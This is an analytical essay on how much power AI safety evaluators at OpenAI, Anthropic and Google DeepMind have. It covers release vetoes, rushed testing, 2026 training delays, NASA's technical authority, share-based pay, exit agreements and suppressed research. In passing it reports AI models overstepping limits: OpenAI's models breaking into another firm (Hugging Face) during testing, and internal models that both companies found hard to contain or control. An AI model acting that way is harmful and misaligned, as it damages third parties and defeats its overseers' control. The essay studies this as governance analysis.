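The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one situation, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. An extra check makes sense here because a company in a race can nearly always make this argument. But the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to judge whether the argument played a "major role".

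According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's rule for changing the policy itself is stricter than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. An evaluator who found such a capability could in effect delay the model until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, reducing the consequences of such a finding. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which include keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, from stricter recommendations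 for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most serious dangers, a finding now leads to a published argument about whether the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic's reason is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones set the pace. It still promises that, if it clearly leads the field, it will delay a highly capable model as needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one advantage of the new reports is that Anthropic can state publicly that the industry's risks are unacceptably high while it carries on. An angrier commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what rivals did.

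Anthropic may be right about the race between AI developers, but its evaluators are in a weaker position than before. They used to have to show only that a model had crossed a threshold, but now they may also have to win an argument about what competitors are doing, which executives know more about than they do.

### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the release decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. Its three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". According to Google's update on AI responsibility (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the forum's work. It is unclear whether the council can reverse the forum's decisions.

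The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* approves of other changes Google made in April 2026, including new, lower danger levels that let the company act on less severe risks. But it calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

Google also has a lot of freedom in how it responds to a finding. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous levels. If a model crosses one but Google judges that it is still far from dangerous, the response may include moving the threshold. That can be reasonable, since a threshold set too low produces false alarms, but it also means that Google can respond to an evaluator's warning by making future warnings less likely.

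Google may consider what other public models can already do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Trust to use much the same marginal-risk argument, but Google's framework has no equivalent step.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Evaluators, through the Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report, and colleagues who criticise it | Evaluators and safety reviewers |
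| Escalate | Safety Advisory Group to leadership, with board committee oversight | Criticism reaches the board and Trust after the decision; separate route for breaches | "Escalation procedures", without details |
| Require a written reason | No rule | The Risk Report must justify the decision, but need not answer each objection | No rule |
| Veto | Chief executive; board safety committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if marginal risk is central | Launch Review forum |
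| Change the framework | Leadership, on the group's advice | Board, after consulting the Trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |

The easiest gap to fill is the lack of a written answer to evaluators' objections. Anthropic already explains its decisions to the public, but a general explanation can leave out the objection an evaluator cared about most. A company could require executives to answer each formal objection in a paragraph and send the objection and answer to the board before the launch. This would delay the launch by no more than a day or so.

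### Hurried launches

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of its framework, then about five months old. In July, The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that staff had felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. They compressed the tests into about a week. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

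OpenAI's leaders made the important decision when they set GPT-4o's release date, before there were any safety findings to overrule. The evaluators could have asked for more time but could not have insisted on it, and the Safety Advisory Group could only have advised a delay. OpenAI later published a medium risk rating for GPT-4o, low enough for release under its framework, so the rush may not have led to the release of a dangerous model. But it showed that a company can follow its release rules while leaving evaluators very little time to find a reason to stop a release.

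In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that testers who once had months now had days. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for tests that a computer can mark, but less convincing for the slower work of finding out what a model can do with expert help. One tester of GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing.

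None of the three frameworks guarantees evaluators a minimum amount of time. A veto would have helped GPT-4o's testers less than a rule that the testing period starts when evaluators receive the final model and that only someone outside the launch team can shorten it.

### Two delays in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its work on GPT-6 Astra after results from its evaluators. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision the same day, and OpenAI's announcement confirms it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes steps beyond those it first announced. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI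 attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI has not named the people who decided. Its two August announcements use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee. Under the framework, the formal decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership.

Still, the evaluators came close to forcing it. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and OpenAI acted when it could not rule that level out. This put the burden of proof on any executive who wanted to continue as before. They would have had to argue that Astra was safe, weeks after the company's models had broken into another firm. The leadership could have called the results too preliminary and asked for another month of tests, but that would have been hard to defend if it had leaked.

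OpenAI also gave employees a limited power to stop work. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't need the chief executive's approval. This power applies to particular training or testing activities, not to product launches.

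Two days before Astra's release, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. Partial releases like this probably help evaluators win concessions, since an executive who would refuse to cancel a launch may agree to restrict one feature. They also make it easier to launch a model that evaluators would prefer to hold back entirely. By late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences.

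Anthropic's leadership put off the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

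No published threshold required Anthropic to delay the release. Its policy lets it pause whenever it likes, as it had clarified in April. Evaluators may have persuaded Amodei, but they could not have compelled the delay or prevented the company from ending it early. Anthropic deserves credit for making a sacrifice that its rules did not require. The delay is still weak evidence about its evaluators' power, because the chief executive could decide both to pause and to resume.

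Six days before Amodei's post, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

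The report relies on people inside the companies, and it doesn't establish how many of them evaluate models or what their tests found. But Anthropic, in its reply, points out a real problem with rules about releases. A company can obey a veto on launching a model and still use it to write code and train its successor. In the summer's break-ins, OpenAI's models did their damage during testing. An evaluator who can only object before a launch may be too late, so the power to stop internal use matters at least as much as the power to stop a launch.

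### NASA's technical authority

After two space shuttle disasters, NASA, the US space agency, has tried giving safety experts a formal power that no launch manager can take away. The first disaster was in 1986, when Challenger broke up. A presidential commission criticised NASA's "silent safety program", and NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

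The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that safety staff had attended the important meetings during the flight but had been too passive for engineers to raise concerns through them. The board blamed the organisation more than the individuals. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety work and decided how much to buy. NASA had cut safety jobs, and a career in safety had lost prestige. The headquarters office created after Challenger had no direct authority over the safety staff working on the shuttle. Managers had also required engineers to show that the wing was unsafe, when the programme should have had to show that it was safe.

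The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant a waiver to fly without meeting one. It would decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control over all the shuttle's safety staff.

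The technical authority would not run the programme or choose a launch date, so it would have no schedule to defend. But a manager who wanted an exception to a safety rule would need a waiver from the authority, which would sit outside the programme. A veto over launches can turn safety checkers into managers, and giving them control over waivers instead avoids much of that risk.

NASA put its chief engineer in charge of a new technical authority and made individual engineers responsible for particular standards. Under Michael Griffin, who became the agency's head in 2005, NASA ran this authority through the directors of its space centres, with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and astronaut health. This kept the experts close to the work, but left them less separate from the programmes than the investigators had proposed, because the centres depended on the programmes for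 work.

In June 2006, NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery even though foam on part of its fuel tank could still break off. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He explained publicly that he thought the risk to the vehicle was acceptable and that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

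One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, any more than earlier flights with foam damage had proved that foam was harmless. The technical authority also had no final veto, since the head of the agency could overrule it. But unlike before Columbia, senior experts objected openly, the person who overruled them took responsibility by name, and everyone could read the reasons. The experts who objected also kept their jobs, and Scolese later ran NASA for several months as acting administrator.

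NASA is a public agency, and losing a shuttle would have hurt it badly, so its leaders had strong reasons to listen to dissent. An AI developer's leaders have weaker reasons, so a written dissent is less effective there unless someone outside management reads it, such as a board committee that can halt a release.

No AI developer has publicly described a technical authority like the one the Columbia investigators wanted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and interprets the policy, but also has to carry it out. At OpenAI, the leadership decides on releases and on changes to the framework. A technical authority would control the thresholds, the minimum testing times and all exceptions to them, while the chief executive would still decide the launch date. The authority could not have cancelled GPT-4o, but anyone who wanted to test the model in a week would have needed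 permission from someone with no stake in the launch.

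## Pay, company shares and careers

Large AI developers pay their staff partly in company shares, so most employees have a stake in a launch. An evaluator can therefore lose money from a delay, even if no manager makes a threat. Bonuses, hopes of promotion and friendships can also make evaluators reluctant to delay a launch.

### Company shares

A salary creates the smallest conflict of interest, because it stays the same whatever the tests find, as long as the evaluator keeps the job. The value of shares depends on how the company does. Technology companies usually promise new employees a certain number of shares, which "vest" (become the employee's property) in instalments, commonly over four years. Employees who leave earlier normally forfeit their unvested shares, and at many companies those who leave before the first vesting date, often a year after they start, get no shares.

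Unvested shares give an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the employer. Vested shares that the evaluator still holds create a different problem, because bad news can lower their price. Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale to investors, called a tender offer, and the company decides who may take part.

Google's and Meta's shares have traded publicly for years, so their evaluators can sell vested shares fairly easily. One AI model also makes up only a small part of either company's value. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have more money at stake in each model.

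Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026). Compton (2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Early staff presumably own far more than recent recruits, so a typical evaluator may have much less than the average.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the offering price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). They were the only existing owners who sold shares in the offering, so no evaluator sold any in it. The first public trade was at $111.50, and the price had fallen to $81.91 by the close on November 24. An evaluator's stake of 100,000 shares would have lost almost $3 million in value in less than a week.

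A stock market listing makes this conflict more visible, because staff can watch the share price react to each piece of news. But it can also ease the conflict, because evaluators who have sold most of their shares have less to lose from a delay and can afford to resign. OpenAI's evaluators may have to wait some time to sell, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the company to list in 2027.

The Information reported that Anthropic was considering making all employees sell shares only on preset schedules, which companies normally require only of top executives and some finance and legal staff. A schedule would stop an evaluator who knew about a dangerous result from choosing to sell before the news came out. But the evaluator would also know the date of the next sale, and would lose less money if a bad finding came out after it.

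Anthropic has some legal protection against pure profit-seeking. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, the company told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It also planned to give employees a special class of shares that have no economic value but carry votes on a few matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Unlike the trustees, the employees have a financial stake in the company.

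Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to play this down, so the wording is weak evidence of its intentions. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic announced its training delay.

### Bonuses, promotion and friends

What evaluators' pay depends on matters more than how high it is. High pay doesn't in itself make a checker timid, and the banks with the best-paid risk officers tended to take less dangerous risks. But if everyone's bonus rises with revenue, evaluators also gain from a quick launch. Even a bonus for finishing evaluations on time penalises an evaluator who finds something strange and asks for another fortnight.

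A company could instead reward evaluators for catching problems that would otherwise have appeared after release. Their success would take longer to measure, and the reward might encourage them to warn about everything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not list bonus criteria for evaluators in their safety frameworks, so outsiders can't tell which behaviour these companies reward.

Promotion can matter more to an evaluator than this year's bonus. Many of the most prestigious jobs at an AI developer are in research and product teams, so an evaluator who wants one may be testing the work of a future boss. Aleksander Mądry, for example, moved from Preparedness to reasoning research. Nothing suggests that the prospect of moving affected his judgment, but less senior evaluators can see that a successful career might lead to research.

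Evaluators can also find it uncomfortable to hold up the work of people they know, even if nobody complains. A delay can leave a friend's year of work unused while a rival launches something similar. Those friends own shares too. If 100 colleagues each held Anthropic's average of $44 million, a 1% fall in the share price would cost them $44 million in total.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI went further than these ordinary incentives by telling departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

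On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had an agreement banning former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

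OpenAI's paperwork gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "general release" if they wanted to keep their shares. A release normally means giving up the right to sue, but this one also contained the ban on criticism. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after only seven days. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

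One former employee refused the first agreement and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own his shares, but because they had no public market, he might have no way to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that he and his wife had thought hard and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his refusal. A person close to OpenAI told Vox they knew of no one before Kokotajlo who hadn't signed.

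Another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says OpenAI dismissed him just before his first shares vested, then offered him the shares, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents. He refused. OpenAI was at least offering him something he had not yet earned in return for his silence, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose pay for work he had already done.

Altman apologised on May 18. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the provision and that he had not known about it. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But Gizmodo reported that Altman and Kwon had signed some documents containing these provisions, and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the agreement restricting what leavers could say.

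It is hard to believe that the whole leadership was unaware of a policy that several executives had signed. But executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about what he knew (Fortune, 2025).

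On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of them. The letter did not guarantee everyone a place in future tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former staff had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company expected this to continue.

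OpenAI may well have been telling the truth when it said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have done harm, because if nearly everyone signed, the company had no need to carry it out.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included bans on criticism like OpenAI's, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Those agreements came with severance pay, so they were closer to Aschenbrenner's offer than to the threat Kokotajlo faced.

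In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers asked the companies, among other things, never to interfere with vested shares as punishment for criticism about risk. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They evidently didn't think the new exit papers had made it safe to use their names.

### When an objection is worth the risk

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine. Suppose an evaluator objects to a launch only when

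p × V > q × L

Here p is the chance that the objection changes the outcome, and V is how much money the evaluator would give up to change it. q is the chance of punishment, and L is what the evaluator would lose if punished.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator thinks objecting has a 10% chance of changing the outcome, and would give up $2 million to change it. Objecting is therefore worth $200,000 to them. They also think it carries a 20% chance of losing their job, which would cost them $2.4 million in unvested shares and $600,000 in lost earnings. The expected cost of objecting is 20% of that $3 million, or $600,000, so the evaluator stays quiet.

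| Situation | p × V | q × L | Does the evaluator object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $200,000 | $600,000 | No |
| Removal protection cuts q from 20% to 5% | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| The shares have vested, so L falls to $600,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| A stronger veto raises p from 10% to 40% | $800,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Weaker measures halve both q and L | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

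Removal protection is a rule that someone can lose a post only for stated causes, or with the consent of someone other than their manager. It makes punishment less likely. Vesting doesn't change the risk of dismissal, but it reduces how much money an evaluator would lose if dismissed, provided that the company can't cancel the vested shares. A stronger veto makes an objection more worth the risk because it is more likely to succeed, though it doesn't protect the evaluator.

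The last row is probably the most useful for a company that wants to avoid drastic changes. Halving only the chance of punishment or only the loss would not be enough, because the expected cost would still be $300,000. Halving both would reduce it to $150,000.

OpenAI's old exit agreements look especially harsh in these terms. A departing employee who believed the paperwork would have put q, the chance of losing the shares, close to 100%. With the same p and V, that person would have signed to protect any holding worth more than about $200,000. Kokotajlo must have valued speaking much more highly, or thought it more likely to do some good.

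The formula leaves out two deterrents that no rule against retaliation can remove. One is the unpleasantness of disappointing colleagues, which an evaluator faces for certain rather than with probability q. The other is the effect of a successful objection on the evaluator's own shares. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, someone with the average holding would lose about $2.2 million, more than the $2 million the evaluator in the example would give up to change the outcome. With that holding, the evaluator would be better off if the objection failed, even with perfect protection from punishment.

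In reality, someone with $44 million can afford to give up more, so V would probably be higher too. Few people do this calculation consciously, but it shows why vesting is not enough while evaluators still hold the shares. A developer could pay them in cash, or help them exchange company shares for a broad investment fund. But evaluators might then earn much less than their colleagues if the company did well, and some of the best would choose other jobs.

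### Evidence from internal auditors

Researchers have not measured how pay or promotion affects AI evaluators, but they have studied internal auditors. Many companies train future managers by having promising recruits audit the business for a few years before promoting them. These auditors may be inspecting the work of a future boss, and so may an AI evaluator who hopes to join a research team.

*The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision* (Messier, Reynolds, Simon and colleagues, 2011) found that companies that used internal audit as a training ground for managers paid higher fees to their outside auditors. This fits with outside auditors trusting those internal teams less and therefore doing more of the checking themselves.

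Higher fees could have other causes, such as more complicated businesses, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave practising outside auditors descriptions of internal audit teams that differed in whether the company used the team to train managers. The participants judged the future managers less objective but no less competent. The experiment is good evidence of what informed outsiders believe, but it doesn't establish that those internal auditors overlooked anything.

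*Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli, Sharp and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring actual harm, using interviews and data on companies' accounts. Companies that rotated people through internal audit on their way to management tended to have lower-quality financial reporting. The researchers found that some safeguards, including effective oversight by the board's audit committee, could offset the problem.

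The result doesn't prove that ambition made the auditors lenient, because people who stay for two years also know less about auditing than people who stay for ten, and companies that rotate their staff may differ in other ways. Whether the cause was ambition or inexperience, an AI developer has a reason to let evaluators build a whole career in evaluation, with senior posts and pay to match. A company could also make evaluators wait a year before joining a team whose model they had tested, which would reduce the temptation to be lenient without ruling out the move.

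The evidence on bonuses supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role on External Auditors' Planning Judgments and Decisions* (DeZoort, Houston and Peters, 2001) reports an experiment in which outside auditors were less willing to rely on internal auditors whose bonuses depended on the company's performance than on those with fixed salaries. *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?* (Chen, Chung, Peters and colleagues, 2017) examined real companies and found higher outside audit fees where the head of internal audit had performance-related pay.

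Both bonus studies rely on the reactions of outside auditors, who could be too suspicious. But auditors have to judge how far to trust an employee's checks as part of their job, and they may be liable if they judge wrongly. If they discount the work of someone with an ordinary company bonus, it seems reasonable to be at least as cautious about an evaluator with millions of dollars in shares.

### Do mission and easy job offers protect evaluators?

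There is a good argument that AI evaluators are less vulnerable than auditors. Many of them took the job because they were worried about dangerous AI, so they place a high value on preventing it, which makes V in the formula large. Other developers, governments and research groups also want their skills, which makes L small.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's early employees came largely from AI research or safety communities, while many later recruits came from product, sales and marketing. Evaluators may still resemble the early employees even as the rest of the company changes. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and publicly criticising it.

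Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, made a related point against the June 2024 letter. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that staff worried about AI risk had always been free to discuss it publicly, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. This fairly describes how openly many researchers talked about catastrophe, but talking about AI risk in general does an employer much less harm than objecting to a launch due next week.

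An evaluator who changes jobs can replace a salary more easily than unvested shares. Suppose an evaluator received shares worth $500,000 on joining, and the part that hasn't vested is now worth $4 million. A rival can easily match the salary, but it has little reason to compensate the evaluator for losing those shares. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and their leaders may be wary of hiring someone with a reputation for delaying launches. Outside groups may welcome that person, but they can rarely offer comparable pay.

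Caring about the mission can even make an evaluator more reluctant to object. Someone who believes their employer is more careful than its rivals may conclude that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. This belief may be correct, but it also suits the financial interests of an evaluator who owns shares, and they would find it hard to know how much the shares had influenced it.

Kokotajlo's resignation is persuasive evidence that he put principle above money, because he knowingly risked most of his family's wealth. Most departures of safety staff are much weaker evidence that they did the same. A list that circulated in May 2024 named seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI in six months, but OpenAI had dismissed two of them. Another, William Saunders, at first declined to explain why he had resigned. At that time, a former employee might have stayed silent because they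 were content, discreet or bound by a signed agreement.

The listings will make resignations harder to interpret. If evaluators leave Anthropic in 2027, some may be unhappy about safety and others may leave because their shares have made them rich. A year without resignations would be just as ambiguous, because evaluators might be satisfied with the company or waiting for their shares to vest.

Resignations also change the team that remains. Suppose 10 of a company's 30 evaluators would object to an unsafe launch. If six of them leave in protest, along with two of the other 20, only four of the remaining 22 would object. The share who would object has fallen from a third to less than a fifth, and the six who left in protest can no longer test the next model.

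## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Evaluators who resign in protest normally have to leave their results behind. Their contracts usually make the work the company's property and require them to keep it confidential, so the company decides what the public learns. Some secrecy is sensible, as with the browser attacks from OpenAI's tests, and a company may rightly hold back a badly done study. But managers can give the same reasons for holding back a sound study that embarrasses them, and outsiders who haven't seen the study can't tell whether those reasons apply.

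A company can prevent or suppress an unwelcome finding by refusing to start the study, or by editing, delaying or declining to publish the report. Most of the documented cases come from research on social media, jobs and biased software. One concerns AI agents that broke their developer's rules. None involves a hidden result from a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking. Developers may be publishing those results honestly, or they may be hiding some that nobody has leaked.

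### Studies that never start

Blocking a study before it starts leaves the least evidence, because no result exists to leak. Savage (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that Meta would not allow research into what share of children were harmed in its virtual reality software. Savage led the company's work on that subject until 2023. A legal counterpart decided which studies could go ahead and checked that reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public.

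Jason Sattizahn, another former Meta researcher, gave a similar account in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He wrote that 44% of virtual reality users in one study reported some harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. According to Sattizahn, Meta then removed questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too risky to know. He also alleged that Meta demanded the erasure of evidence that people had asked underage users in Germany for nude photos and sex acts.

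A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that the claims were "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. The company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and had approved nearly 180 virtual reality and related studies since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. It defended deleting data by saying that privacy law requires this when a company has collected information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In written answers to the senators, Sattizahn called Meta's responses "dishonest, at best" (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025), and Savage also rejected them (*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, 2025).

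These remain allegations, though both researchers made them to Congress, where lying is a crime. Meta's figure doesn't contradict them, because a company can approve 180 studies and still refuse the one that would produce the most damaging findings. A list of the proposals Meta rejected would be more informative.

In 2020, Meta's scientists began Project Mercury, a study with the survey firm Nielsen of what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a court filing by school districts described in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). The filing alleges that Meta cancelled further work and blamed the result on hostile media coverage, although an employee privately insisted that the result was valid. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because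 the method was flawed.

The method did have a weakness, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit and may expect to feel better. But *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, 2020) reports a larger experiment of the same kind, run without Meta's control, that also found a small improvement in well-being. That makes it less likely that Meta's result was just an error. The weakness was also a reason to run a better study.

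Lawsuits give companies another reason not to investigate the dangers of their products. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles saw Meta's internal research, and Meta lost both cases. Vanian (2026) pointed out in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that research a company once commissioned to look responsible can become a liability. A lawyer at an AI developer could reasonably conclude that the company would be easier to defend in court if it had never measured a danger. Safety frameworks limit this temptation by committing developers to test for certain dangers, but each developer chooses which dangers to include.

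### Legal review and softened wording

In 2020 Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its usual checks on research papers. Reuters reported in December that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. Reviewers had asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light in at least three papers. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

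Google said publicly that its scientists had substantial freedom, and in early 2021 its research managers promised staff a clearer review process. Internal documents show that the review existed and that a manager asked for a positive tone, but not that any paper reached a false conclusion as a result. Several Google researchers nevertheless believed that the company was interfering with studies of harm.

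Softened wording is hard to catch because every sentence can still be true. Sattizahn alleged that Meta required reports on harm in its virtual reality products to present the problem as industry-wide. Other companies' products may well have had the same problem, but readers would not learn that the data came from Meta's. An AI developer could similarly write that "frontier models" sometimes deceive users when its evaluators had tested only its own models.

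Lawyers can also control what a company's own executives read. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states showed a federal jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting important information on teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram (MLex, 2026). Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency in court. The jury never ruled, because Meta agreed the next day to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety measures (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but if the employees' complaint was accurate, lawyers at an AI developer could also cut a report before its board reads it.

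### Refusing publication

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. In November 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked to know who had reviewed the paper, among other conditions for staying, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says she was fired.

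Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also objected that the authors had allowed one day for a review that needed two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. Independent reviewers accepted the paper for an academic conference, which published it in March 2021, though Dean could still have been right about the missing references. Both sides agree that Google refused permission to publish, but they disagree about whether it did so because of the paper's quality or to avoid embarrassment.

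Facebook (now Meta) had not published the studies that its former employee Frances Haugen gave to The Wall Street Journal in 2021. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. It also said that on 11 of the 12 issues in one survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

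Facebook had a point, because the slide overstated the survey and asking girls what they think Instagram does to them can't establish what it does. But outsiders could debate this only because Haugen had leaked the slides. Both Savage and Sattizahn say that Meta responded to the leak by tightening its control over research, so the disclosure may have made later findings harder to obtain. In July 2026 Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had also restricted a large study of young Instagram users (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

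OpenAI's economists have made similar complaints. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as job losses. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left that September, told colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Sources said at least one other member of the team had left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats Wired's main claims.

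OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work that covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had a responsibility to build solutions. Cunningham's message is strong evidence of how one economist saw the team. The claim that OpenAI held back particular results comes from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company can judge whether the papers deserved publication without seeing them.

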